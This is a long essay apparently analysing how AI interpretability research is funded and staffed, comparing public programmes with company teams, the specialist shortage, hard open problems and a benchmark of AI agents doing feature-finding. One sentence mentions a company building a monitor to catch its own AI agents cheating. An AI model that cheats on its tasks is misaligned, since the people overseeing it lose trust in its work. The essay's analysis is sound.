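Some useful research has no obvious buyer. A careful study showing that a popular method does not work could save many groups time and money, but the company that sells the method would not want to pay for it. A government contract that requires a working tool might not cover it either. A donor can fund the study simply because its result is important.

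Donors can also support organizations that check on AI companies. A nonprofit funded by grants has less to lose by reporting an unwelcome finding than a startup that hopes to sell software to the company it is examining. However, the nonprofit still needs the company's permission to look inside a closed model.

The most obvious risk of relying on a few donors is that one may suddenly disappear, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. A university could cover a missing grant for a few months, but a new nonprofit with one main donor might have to lay off its researchers.

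Donors can also narrow a field without meaning to. If two or three funders provide most of the grants, researchers learn what those funders like and write proposals to match. Researchers whose ideas are rejected by all of them have few other places to apply. Public agencies reduce this problem by using different reviewers, but less so when a philanthropy helps design the public program, as Open Philanthropy did with NSF.

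The same person may also be both an investor and a philanthropist in this field. Eric Schmidt, for example, invested in Goodfire's Series B and co-founded Schmidt Sciences. There is no sign that this has affected any grant. But if a university group applied to Schmidt Sciences for a grant to test Goodfire's claims, the foundation would have to decide whether to fund research that could lower the value of its co-founder's investment. It could disclose such interests and leave the decision to outside reviewers.

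## How public and private budgets compare

By rough estimate, US and British government programs spend $8 million to $27 million a year on interpretability, while the interpretability teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together cost $23 million to $560 million. Few funders publish a figure for interpretability alone, so both ranges depend heavily on assumptions about team sizes, pay and compute. Staffing appears more similar than spending, with governments funding an estimated 31 to 141 full-time researchers and the three companies employing an estimated 33 to 160.

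### Comparisons that mislead

An AI Forge award pays for a research team, so the fair comparison is with the cost of Anthropic's interpretability team and the compute that team uses. Anthropic's entire bill for compute and infrastructure is a poor comparison, because the company needs data centers to train models and serve customers whether or not anyone studies how the models work. That bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which is more than 6,000 times the largest award in AI Forge's first cycle.

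NSF's grant to Ziyu Yao is worth $674,100, nearly half the maximum AI Forge award, but it covers five years, while an AI Forge award covers one. A team with the maximum award can therefore spend about eleven times as much per year as Yao can.

Valuations can also confuse budget comparisons. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). The valuation is roughly the price of a new share multiplied by the number of shares, and the company can't spend it. Even the money raised is a poor guide to spending, because Anthropic also pays its costs out of sales. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, and concludes that it had spent very little. But its compute bill for a single quarter was about as large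 as that $10 billion difference.

Budget requests and funding announcements can be lower or higher than the final amounts. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress for about $3.9 billion for NSF, and Congress enacted about $8.7 billion. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice on the forum LessWrong, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle then capped them at $1.5 million.

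### What the company teams might cost

A rough estimate for each company needs three numbers: how many people work on interpretability, what each of them costs in pay and overheads, and how much compute each one uses. The annual cost is then:

team size × (pay and overheads per person + compute per person)

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's team | 20 people | 100 people | Guess |
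| Google DeepMind's team | 8 people | 30 people | Eight people signed its 2025 statement; the high figure is a guess |
| OpenAI's team | 5 people | 30 people | Guess |
| Pay and overheads per person | $500,000 | $1.5 million | Guess, including shares and benefits |
| Compute per person | $200,000 | $2 million | Rented GPUs, plus AI agents in the high case |

The low compute figure covers eight high-end GPUs per researcher all year at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each (8 × 8,760 hours × $3 = $210,240, rounded down). The high figure covers 53 GPUs per researcher, for about $1.4 million, plus $600,000 of AI agents, the amount a typical OpenAI researcher would use in a year at October's rate. A company that owns its GPUs may pay less than the rental price, but it gives up whatever it could have earned by using them for customers.

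In the low case, Anthropic's team has 20 people at $700,000 each and costs $14 million a year. In the high case, it has 100 people at $3.5 million each and costs $350 million. If Anthropic published just the team's size, the gap would shrink from 25-fold to fivefold.

### Annual spending by funder

Grants and government programs need a different conversion because their researchers cost less. The table below uses an assumed cost of $150,000 to $300,000 per researcher-year. The lower rate fits a university group of mostly doctoral students and postdocs. For example, the ELLIS Institute's project for AISI comes to at most about $134,000 per researcher-year. The higher rate fits senior staff and defense contractors. The low estimate of researcher-years is the low spending figure divided by the higher rate, and the high estimate is the high spending figure divided by the lower rate. For AISI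 and the three large companies, the number of researcher-years equals the assumed team size.

| Funder | Spending per year | Status | Researcher-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, XAI program | $18.4 million | Published | 61–122 | Average for fiscal 2017–2020, including one year's request |
| AI Forge, interpretability only | $1.5–5 million | Estimated | 5–33 | One to three or so full-size awards, without compute |
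| NSF, NDIF | $2.3 million | Published | 8–15 | $9 million spread over four years |
| NSF, individual grants | $0.7–4.0 million | Estimated | 2–27 | 5 to 30 grants the size of Yao's |
| AISI's own researchers | $1.8–10.4 million | Estimated | 10–30 | Salary and pension, plus $50,000–$200,000 each for compute |
| Alignment Project | $1.8–5.4 million | Estimated | 6–36 | 10–30% of $36 million, over two years |
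| Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences | $2.5–8.3 million | Estimated | 8–56 | A tenth to a third of $50 million, over two years |
| Goodfire | $15–75 million | Estimated | 21–107 | Series B spent over two to five years, half to all of it on research, at $700,000 per person |
| Anthropic | $14–350 million | Estimated | 20–100 | Company assumptions above |
| Google DeepMind | $5.6–105 million | Estimated | 8–30 | Company assumptions above |
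| OpenAI | $3.5–105 million | Estimated | 5–30 | Company assumptions above |

The government total of $8 million to $27 million covers the five current programs, from AI Forge to the Alignment Project. It leaves out Europe and China, for which there are no usable figures, and it includes some private money, because companies and foundations paid for part of the Alignment Project.

The ranges are so wide that the three companies could employ anywhere from about a quarter as many to about five times as many interpretability researchers as the government programs support. Unless its assumptions are badly wrong, the table does rule out the impression, given by the size of Anthropic's data centers, that public funding is thousands of times too small to matter.

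Researcher-years also don't reflect differences between researchers. A first-year doctoral student and a senior Anthropic engineer each count as one. The engineer can experiment on Claude's weights with far more compute and will probably learn more about how the largest models behave, but the student may be able to spend five years on a question that the engineer's manager would drop after one.

The XAI program cost about as much per year as the midpoint of the range for all five current programs combined, and prices have risen since. The US and British governments now talk about interpretability much more than in 2017, but they may not be spending much more on it.

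### OpenAI's $2,400 a day

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how AI agents are changing the company's research, and is based on the list prices an outside customer would pay.

Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to:

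$2,400 × 250 = $600,000

The maximum award in AI Forge's first cycle was $1.5 million, so the share is:

$600,000 ÷ $1,500,000 = 40%

A typical OpenAI researcher therefore uses AI that would cost an outsider 40% of what an AI Forge team has for all its salaries, travel and overhead. A university team of five working the same way would use $3 million of AI, twice the cap. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the heaviest users at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of AI a day, which would be $5.75 million a year.

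The cap on AI Forge awards excludes compute, so a team would not necessarily have to give up 40% of its award to keep up. If it made a good enough case, it could in principle have the same agents as an OpenAI researcher and still spend the whole award on people. It is unclear whether the program will approve compute requests that large.

OpenAI's own costs are also lower than $600,000, presumably much lower, since a company doesn't charge itself a profit margin. The median covers researchers of all kinds. Interpretability researchers may use more AI than their colleagues, because they run many small experiments that agents can repeat, or less, if agents are bad at interpreting odd patterns of activity.

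The annual figure is also based on the false assumption that every month is like October. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds very fast recent growth in the same measure. If the median had doubled every month for a year, the total for the twelve months to October would be about $100,000, with $50,000 in October, $25,000 in September, and so on back. Growth was probably slower in the earlier months, which would make the total higher. If the median doubled again in November, the annual rate would reach $1.2 million.

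OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but as The Rundown AI points out, running time is a poor measure of the output's quality. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. Still, they evidently valued the help. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team for three months with frontier agents.

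This hypothetical answer comes from employees of a company that sells agents, so it probably overstates the benefit. But if agents help even half as much, headcount understates the effective size of the companies' interpretability teams. In that case, a public funder might also help a small university group more by paying for agent credits than by slightly raising its salary budget, particularly if the companies provide the credits at well below list price.

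### Federal AI research and company research as a whole

Funding for AI research in general is much larger than any amount in the table. NSF alone requested $655.23 million for AI in fiscal 2027, and DARPA and other agencies also fund AI research. Most of NSF's request is unrelated to explaining how models work.

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to the trade magazine R&D World, more than Merck or Eli Lilly. At that rate it would spend about $19.5 billion in a year, roughly 30 times NSF's request for AI. The interpretability team's share would be between 0.07% and 1.8%, using the low and high estimates above. Some of this research spending is also part of the compute bill, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

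You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023, compared with an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Interpretability's share of spending at such a company could fall even if its team grew every year. If the team's cost had risen tenfold since 2023, it would still have fallen by about nine-tenths relative to compute spending.

### The case for public money

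The standard economic argument for public funding is that companies do too little research because rivals share the benefit. Suppose a better way of tracing an AI agent's mistakes would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies $4 million. The method is worth developing because it would save $20 million in total, but no company would pay $10 million to save $4 million. The five could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. If a government spent the $10 million and published the method, the companies would save $20 million, and their customers might also benefit.

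The result changes if the benefit is uneven. If the method would save the largest company $15 million, that company would develop it without help. A grant would then save the company $10 million and produce nothing new. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and each would get a large share of the benefit from understanding them better. The standard argument is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for an industry with hundreds of small firms.

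The case for public funding is stronger where the people who would benefit are not customers. A loan applicant who gets a misleading reason for a refusal has no contract with the company that built the model, and would not pay for research to improve the explanation. Companies also have little reason to pay for user studies, because they can often sell a plausible explanation without them.

Governments can also create demand for explanations through regulation. Regulation B requires US lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, so a lender that uses a language model to make these decisions needs a way to find those reasons. If regulators enforced the rule strictly, lenders would have a reason to pay for explanations that are accurate as well as convincing. Strict enforcement would cost taxpayers less than a research program, but it would only help if somebody had already worked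 out how to produce such explanations.

In NSF's announcement of AI Forge, Matthew Marge, who manages the program, defends public funding by saying that AI companies build and commercialize large models, while universities are "engines of deep, foundational research". Interpretability research has not always followed this division. Anthropic did much of the basic work on superposition and circuits, and a university built NDIF, which is mostly an engineering project. Marge's description fits the field better now than it did in 2024, since the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved toward work that could be useful sooner.

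### What the Federation of American Scientists proposes

A policy fellow's memo sets out the Federation of American Scientists' case for faster progress on interpretability. It cites forecasts of AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027, and Amodei's estimate that understanding models reliably could take five to ten years. If both are right, the government will have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and holding back while other countries go ahead. The fellow received comments from Lee Sharkey and other interpretability researchers, whose field would benefit from the proposals.

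Developers can already edit individual facts in a model or remove secrets it has memorized, but these operations tend to damage its other abilities. A better understanding of how models store knowledge might reduce this damage and explain why jailbreaks keep working.

The federation's first proposal is money, though it names no amount. It wants the national AI research plan to make interpretability a strategic priority, and Congress to pay for grants and prizes through agencies such as DARPA and NSF. It also suggests several less familiar tools:

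- tax credits for companies that do or invest in interpretability research, and for companies that adopt interpretable systems
- advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product that meets a set standard if someone develops it
- "buyer-of-first-resort" arrangements, in which agencies become the first customers for interpretability platforms.

Tax credits would be the easiest of these to waste. A 20% credit on all interpretability spending would give $10 million to a company that already spends $50 million, even if it did nothing new. Limiting the credit to increases in spending would avoid that, but companies would still be tempted to relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability. Tax officials would have trouble objecting, since researchers disagree about what the term includes.

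Under a purchase commitment, the government pays only for success, so it wastes little money, but it has to define success years in advance. For a vaccine, that might be a certain level of protection in a trial. Interpretability has no accepted equivalent, and the federation itself says that standard benchmarks may be premature. Grants depend less on such a definition, because a funder can support good work without knowing exactly what it will produce.

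The second proposal is for research agreements between government agencies, AI companies and interpretability organizations. Government security experts would attack AI systems intended for high-stakes uses, as DARPA plans to do in SABER, and interpretability researchers would try to find and repair the causes of any failures. The agencies know what a serious military failure looks like, which most AI researchers don't. A company could also agree to let outside researchers examine a closed model's internals, which a grant can't arrange. The federation doesn't specify that level of access, though, and without it the researchers could only run the tests available to any other customer.

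Under the third proposal, government agencies would prefer interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes work, and would count a lack of understanding as a cost. For example, an agency might choose between an opaque system for $10 million and one for $11 million whose decisions its engineers can partly trace. If the agency expects failures it can't diagnose to add $2 million to the cost of the opaque system, that system costs $12 million in total and the other is the better buy.

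Nobody knows how to calculate the $2 million. The federation accepts that agencies would need to rank systems by how interpretable they are, and that this is difficult. Until such a ranking exists, a supplier could win contracts with explanations that read well but don't match what the model did. Government orders would also have to be very large to change how frontier models are built. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion in May 2026. The preference might have more effect on smaller suppliers, which depend more on government contracts.

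IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* summarizes a related memo that the federation published. The memo recommends a consortium of government, companies and universities, with fast grants and prizes, and an NSF fellowship that would train early-career researchers and supply staff to run the grants. AI Forge has a consortium and short awards but no fellowship. It is unclear whether the memo influenced the program, since other groups were making similar suggestions.

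### Would companies do this work anyway?

The main objection to public funding is that AI companies need interpretability research, already fund it and publish a good deal of it. They have to explain failures and reassure cautious customers. OpenAI was interested enough to consider buying Goodfire, and the Federation of American Scientists itself credits companies with several of the field's recent milestones.

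Companies publish a surprising amount of their interpretability research. Google DeepMind, for example, publicly reported its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. A company that cared only about keeping the benefits of its research would have hidden those results from competitors. Publishing helps a company recruit researchers and build a reputation for safety, which may be worth more to it than a lead in interpretability. As long as companies keep publishing for these reasons, the argument that they underinvest because rivals can copy them is weaker in practice than in theory.

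The objection applies more to some kinds of work than to others. A company has a strong reason to develop a monitor that catches its own agents cheating, because customers will leave if it doesn't. Public money spent on the same monitor might only save the company the expense. But the company has much less reason to fund a ten-year attempt to reverse-engineer a model, a trial with loan officers, or an outside test that could embarrass it. For example, AISI's replication of an Anthropic method on GLM-5 produced no new technique, but it gave outsiders independent evidence that the method works.

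The federation also quotes AI company researchers who say the field needs "significant investment in 'basic science'". This is some evidence that the companies' own efforts fall short, but it is not very strong, because a company would welcome basic research that somebody else pays for.

Before funding a project, a public funder could ask whether a frontier company would lose money by not doing the same work within a year or two. If so, the company will probably do it, and the funder's money is better spent on access, replication or a longer project. By this test, AI Forge's black-box challenge was a better use of public money than its challenge on automated interpretability, which Anthropic wants for its own purposes.

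### Does public money add to private effort or replace it?

Measuring a grant's effect directly would require knowing what would have happened without it, and there is little direct evidence of this kind for interpretability research. Existing programs provide some indirect evidence.

The XAI program's user studies are probably the clearest example of public money adding something, since few other researchers test explanations on people. Companies seem very unlikely to have paid for such studies at the time.

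Anthropic had Garçon for its own staff three years before NSF announced its grant for NDIF, but no company gave universities a comparable service in that time. NSF therefore paid for something that companies had shown was useful but had little reason to provide to outsiders.

The evidence from shared programs is more ambiguous. Companies offered up to $51 million in credits and support for the NAIRR pilot, against $30 million in federal funding, so public money may have attracted private contributions. But cloud credits also help win future customers, so the companies might have given them away without a federal program. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project probably reached some researchers OpenAI would never have funded on its own, but it could also have come from a budget already intended for outside safety research.

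AISI could find out more at little cost by asking, in two years, what happened to the shortlisted projects it didn't fund. It shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, leaving 41 teams with proposals good enough to develop in full but no grant. If most of the 41 found other money and did the work anyway, the grants probably largely replaced private or philanthropic funding. If most dropped their plans, the funded work probably wouldn't have happened without the grants. The funded teams were stronger on average, so the fairest comparison would be between proposals just above and just below the cutoff. DARPA could do the same with the AI Forge teams that lose at Pitch Day.

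Such a study should also record who did the work, because extra funding produces more research only if someone is free to do it. If a university wins an AI Forge award and staffs it with three people who would otherwise have worked on a different interpretability project, the program changes what they study but adds no researcher-years. If the university hires them away from a company, three researchers move from the private total to the public one.

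## The shortage of specialists and its effect on hard problems

Probably only a few hundred people in the world do interpretability research full time. In a 2025 count, more than half of the people at interpretability organizations worked for Anthropic or Goodfire. Beginners are easy to find, but experienced supervisors and long-term posts are scarce. AI agents can now run some of the experiments, but in a September 2026 test the best agent scored well below human experts, and several misread their own results.

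### How many people do this work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists organizations that do technical AI safety research and estimates how many full-time workers each one has. The estimates for 2025 total about 600 workers, including 122 at the ten organizations categorized under interpretability.

| Organization | Full-time workers, 2025 |
|---|---|
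| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group, Northeastern University | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group, MIT | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| Total | 122 |

The post's author looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess. The post assigns each organization to only one category. It lists Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers under miscellaneous research, so the 122 leaves out the company's interpretability team. The 122 also leaves out interpretability researchers at OpenAI and AISI. But some of Anthropic's 40 researchers may work on other kinds of safety.

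One reader noticed that each new version of the count raises the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher than the current count. For interpretability, that would mean 183 to 244 people. The author replied that some of the revision came from a change in method, so the reader's correction may be too large.

University researchers are probably the biggest omission. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists authors from more than a dozen universities and academic institutes, but only one of these, MIT, has a group among the ten organizations in the table. Many academics also divide their time between interpretability and other subjects, which makes them hard to count.

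More than 600 people attended a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. That is about five times the 122 full-time workers, but the audience presumably included students, part-time researchers and people from neighboring fields.

The growth rate is also uncertain. The post estimates that the number of technical safety researchers grew 21% a year. But it assumes that every organization has had its present staff since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as early as 2010. This inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower than it was. The author's separate estimate for 2022 was 300 people, and a rise from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year. That comparison makes growth look faster than it was, because the newer count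 includes organizations the older one missed.

### Where specialists work and what they earn

Anthropic and Goodfire employ 69 of the 122 people in the table, or 57%. The two university groups have 17, or 14%. Even if the count missed 50 academics, the two companies would still employ 40% of the total.

Pay helps explain this. AISI offers most of its interpretability recruits $114,000 to $127,000 a year. A researcher at a frontier AI company probably costs at least $500,000 in pay, shares and overheads, though that figure is a guess. If it is right, a company spends as much on one researcher as AISI spends on three or four. A university that relies on NSF awards the size of Yao's is even less able to compete on pay.

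For some researchers, access to the weights of a frontier model is a further reason to join a company.

The concentration affects public debate as well as research. Sharkey and colleagues point out that companies publish selectively and often have a financial interest in what their researchers find. They also describe how others can misuse the field's results. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK House of Lords committee that AI models were no longer black boxes because recent advances had "resolved this issue", a claim Sharkey and colleagues call false. A legislator who wanted a second opinion would find few experts who understand the research and have no stake in the answer.

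### A shortage of people or of posts?

Funders have no trouble finding applicants, so the shortage of specialists is not simply due to a lack of interest in the field. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 grants, and nearly 130 universities told DARPA they wanted to take part in AI Forge.

Training programs suggest that the difficulty lies in supervision. The largest in AI safety is probably MATS, a nonprofit that pairs people who want to enter the field with established researchers for a few months. Its summer 2026 program was its biggest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Mentors came from groups such as Anthropic, AISI and LawZero. MATS needed almost one mentor for each fellow because research supervision means going through one person's experiments in detail every week, whereas a university lecturer can teach 120 students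 alone.

Applicants first fill in a form that takes an hour or two. Those who get further face some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor they want to work with (MATS). Because the form is so short, people can easily apply even if they doubt they will get in, so a low acceptance rate would not prove that the program was turning away hundreds of capable researchers. The later tests are more informative, because a mentor with room for one or two people has good reason to pick those who need the least teaching. This leaves out the beginners who would gain most from it.

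MATS reports that 75% of those who finished its program before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The field therefore seems able to employ most people who complete a good training program. However, MATS selects strong applicants, some of whom would have found such jobs anyway. The figure also combines several fields, so it does not show how many alumni work on interpretability.

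A single MATS summer program could increase the number of interpretability researchers by roughly 15%. Interpretability accounts for about a fifth of the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. If a fifth of the 120 summer fellows also worked on it, that would be 24 people. If 75% of them stayed, the field would add 18 researchers to its existing 122. MATS moved to three programs a year in 2026, although the others may be smaller.

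The shortage is mainly of experienced people and of posts in which they can train others. Money alone fixes this slowly. Suppose a university has two senior interpretability researchers, each able to supervise four juniors well. A grant for eight juniors would double or triple the group's output within a year or two. A grant for 20 would leave 12 of them without proper supervision unless the university hired three more seniors, probably from another interpretability group, which would shrink as a result.

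Beginners become senior researchers only if they have jobs that last long enough. A ten-week fellowship followed by a 12-month project gives a person about 14 months of experience. A funder that wanted more supervisors in 2030 would have to start funding five-year posts now.

### Four problems and what they need

In their review, Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network's mechanisms into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the description is true. They then ask what people could do with the results. The table lists one problem from the first step, one from the third, the problem of applying the methods to the largest models, and one possible use.

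| Problem | Main skills | Access | Would more people help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that an explanation is true | Experimental design, statistics | Open models, modest compute | Yes, soon |
| Deciding what a network's parts are | Mathematics, learning theory | Small models | Only with new ideas |
| Covering a whole frontier model | Large-scale engineering | Weights and many GPUs | Partly |
| Learning new science from a model | Machine learning and a science | Scientific data, sometimes a laboratory | Yes, with the right mix |

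The answers in the last column are judgments based on the reasons for delay, which differ a good deal between problems.

#### Checking that an explanation is true

Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. In one case they cite, people tried to interpret a pattern of activity in the language model BERT by reading the sentences that activated it most. They reached very different answers depending on which collection of text the sentences came from. Anyone who had used only one collection would have reached a clear but misleading answer.

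Even careful work can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as combining two rotations of a shape into one. In 2023 one team published an explanation of the method the networks used. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. If the first two teams could miss something in networks this simple, a single study of a commercial chatbot deserves considerable caution.

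Explaining a single decision poses a further problem. Researchers often look for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a task, and test whether it behaves like the full network on average. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can pass this test and still be a poor guide to any individual case. A lender could have an accurate account of how its model treats applicants in general and still give a particular applicant the wrong reason for its decision.

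Researchers can check an explanation of a network in several ways. They can use it to predict what the network will do in a new situation, or to build a replacement for part of the network and see whether the network still works. They can also test their methods on a network whose workings they already know because someone wrote its weights by hand. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers have often done too little of this because it takes so much time and thought.

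Replication is the clearest case of delay caused by too few people. Replicating a study on an open model takes a competent researcher, a few months and a modest amount of compute. But it rarely leads to a famous paper or a better product, so a field where most specialists have urgent work for an employer will do little of it. Ten such replications, at about $100,000 each, would cost a funder less than the largest AI Forge award.

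Some of the delay comes from poor coordination. Biologists learned a great deal because thousands of laboratories studied the same species of fruit fly, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on a network to study in the same way. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the ideal network would be open and cheap to run, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. A finding that held for only one copy would be suspect. Funders could encourage agreement by asking grant recipients to repeat their main experiment on one shared model, which would require few extra staff.

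#### Deciding what a network's parts are

Neural networks have no parts as obvious as the pistons in a car engine. Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that working out how to divide a network correctly is a central problem, and say that researchers still lack a satisfying definition of a feature.

Sparse autoencoders assume that each concept is a direction in the network's activity and that only a few concepts are active at once. This assumption works well enough to produce many features that people can recognize, but it leaves out how features relate to one another. If a model arranged the months of the year in a circle, a list of twelve separate features would not show that December is next to January. The features also describe the signals that pass through the network rather than the weights that turn one signal into the next.

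More compute does not solve this. A larger autoencoder reproduces the network's activity with fewer errors, but in the extreme case it would have one feature for every piece of text in its training data. It would then reproduce the activity perfectly without explaining any of it.

Nobody knows how to proceed on the hard problems, and a hundred new engineers working on better autoencoders might not help. More mathematicians might, since each could try a different idea, but no funder could set a date for success. Barez and colleagues classify fully understanding a network as long-term work that scales poorly, and note that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

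The shortage of specialists still affects who can work on hard problems. When supervisors are scarce, employers assign them to problems with nearer deadlines. Anthropic's interpretability team prefers work that it expects to help within 18 months, and AI Forge funds projects for a year. Theory is fairly cheap. Ten researchers at $200,000 a year could work on a theoretical problem for ten years for $20 million, a little over a quarter of what DARPA budgeted for the XAI program. It would be harder to find ten good people willing to spend a decade on something that might fail.

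#### Covering a whole frontier model

Most published studies explain one behavior or look at one layer. As of January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues knew of no public attempt to apply autoencoders to every part of a model. Each layer needs its own autoencoder, and it was unclear whether the relative cost rises or falls as models grow.

Barez and colleagues give a more recent example. Training cross-layer transcoders, the type of substitute network Anthropic used for circuit tracing, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. They therefore consider frontier models out of reach, but the cost is less prohibitive than that suggests. If training for the 9-billion-parameter model takes 5,000 GPU-hours at $3 each, it costs $15,000. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 311 times as large. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the same job would take about 1.6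 million GPU-hours and cost about $4.7 million. No university group could pay that from an ordinary grant, but a frontier AI company easily could. However, the cost may rise faster than the model's size, and several trial runs would multiply it.

The mixture-of-experts design used in many large models makes them harder to study. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, sometimes 256 or more, and a router chooses a few of them for each word. A researcher who changes the activity in one layer may also change which experts the router chooses in later layers. If the model's answer changes, it is hard to tell whether the altered activity or the new choice of experts caused it.

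Engineers who can run such experiments across hundreds of GPUs are also the ones AI companies want for training models, so the shortage is severe and expensive to fix. But more engineers would solve only part of the problem, because labeling a model's features does not explain how those features combine to produce an answer.

#### Learning new science from a model

A network trained on scientific data may pick up patterns that scientists have not noticed. Sharkey and colleagues mention researchers who studied a network trained on images of immune cells and found previously unknown features of cell shape that help predict which proteins a cell makes. Another group used a network trained on mugshots and judges' decisions to study how defendants' faces affected those decisions.

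Few scientists can make discoveries by studying what a model has learned, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the science in question. In biology, for example, someone who doesn't know the field might dismiss an important discovery as noise or mistake a textbook fact for a new one. Sharkey and colleagues describe this combination of expertise as rare in many fields.

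A team can combine expertise in interpretability and in a scientific field even if no member has both. Goodfire's project with Prima Mente, for example, paired interpretability researchers with a company that understood epigenetic data. Since the methods already work in some cases, the main limit is how many such teams the field can staff. Each team takes interpretability specialists away from safety research, unless the scientists learn to do more of the work themselves.

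### Fellowships, joint appointments and visas

Fellowships are the quickest way to add people. For its autumn 2026 program, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. At $3 per GPU-hour, the compute budget pays for three to four high-end GPUs running continuously. That is enough for a trainee to do serious experiments on mid-sized open models, which many doctoral students cannot do.

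The same compute would cost $96,000 over a full year, more than the $60,000 stipend. If a university hired a MATS graduate on a normal salary but without a compute budget, the graduate might be less productive than they were as a trainee. Some summer fellows could extend their projects by six months or more, which reduces the risk that a promising study ends with the program.

Joint appointments let a specialist work for a company without giving up students. Some already exist. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists Belinda Li under both MIT and Anthropic, and Fazl Barez under both the University of Oxford and Martian. When a professor with five doctoral students moves to a company full time, all five need a new supervisor. Moving for half the week lets the professor keep supervising them, though with less time, and the students may learn about problems that only people inside the company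 see.

The arrangement makes professors less independent. A professor paid by an AI company may be reluctant to publish a finding that embarrasses it, and may have learned things in confidence that affect what the students can work on. A university could reduce these problems by letting students choose topics unrelated to the company and by having someone other than the professor approve the students' publications.

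Immigration rules also limit who can do the work, and where. MATS covers the cost of a J-1 exchange visitor visa for fellows who need one to train in the United States. But some J-1 holders must return home for two years before they can get an ordinary work visa, so a specialist trained in the United States may then have to leave.

Foreign researchers who stay may be ineligible for some public funding. AI Forge, for instance, does not let people on temporary visas lead its projects. DARPA may have security reasons for such rules, but they shrink an already small pool of potential leaders. Companies can hire these researchers to do similar work on more capable models.

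Britain's Alignment Project partly avoids the problem by sending money abroad, so the team in Tübingen, for instance, doesn't need British visas. This works best for research on open models, because a government or company that needs people to work with secret weights will usually want them on site.

### How well AI agents do interpretability research

If the supply of specialists grows slowly, AI agents might do some of their work. Researchers already use language models to label features and test the labels, and newer systems also choose their own experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one such system, which explains known features and searches for new ones.

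*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested how well ten AI agents could do one common task. Each agent received a concept, such as the Portuguese language, cats or tax filing, and had to find the feature that best represented it in a mid-sized open model from Google. The model's autoencoder had 131,072 features for the relevant layer. The agent could write its own test sentences, see which features they activated and compare candidates for as long as it chose before submitting one feature. Each agent did 20 such tasks, three times each.

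The researchers compared each submission with a feature that human experts had chosen, using three scores:

- **Prominence.** The researchers ranked all the features by how strongly they responded to texts about the concept. The score is 100 × 2*e* / (*a* + *e*), where *e* is the average rank of the experts' feature and *a* is that of the agent's. If the experts' feature came second on average and the agent's came sixth, the agent scored 100 × 4/8 = 50.
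- **Selectivity.** Let *p* be the chance that the feature responds more strongly to a text about the concept than to some other text. The score is 100 × (2*p* − 1), or zero if that is negative. A feature that gets 95% of such pairs right scores 90.
- **Steering.** The researchers turned the feature up while the model answered ordinary questions, and another AI model rated from 0 to 4 how much the answers expressed the concept. They did the same with the model unchanged and with a random change of the same size. Each point by which the feature beat the better of these two controls was worth 25.

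| Score | Human experts | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence | 100.0 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that responds to the right texts, but much worse at finding one that changes what the model does. The second skill matters more for showing that a feature causes the model's behavior.

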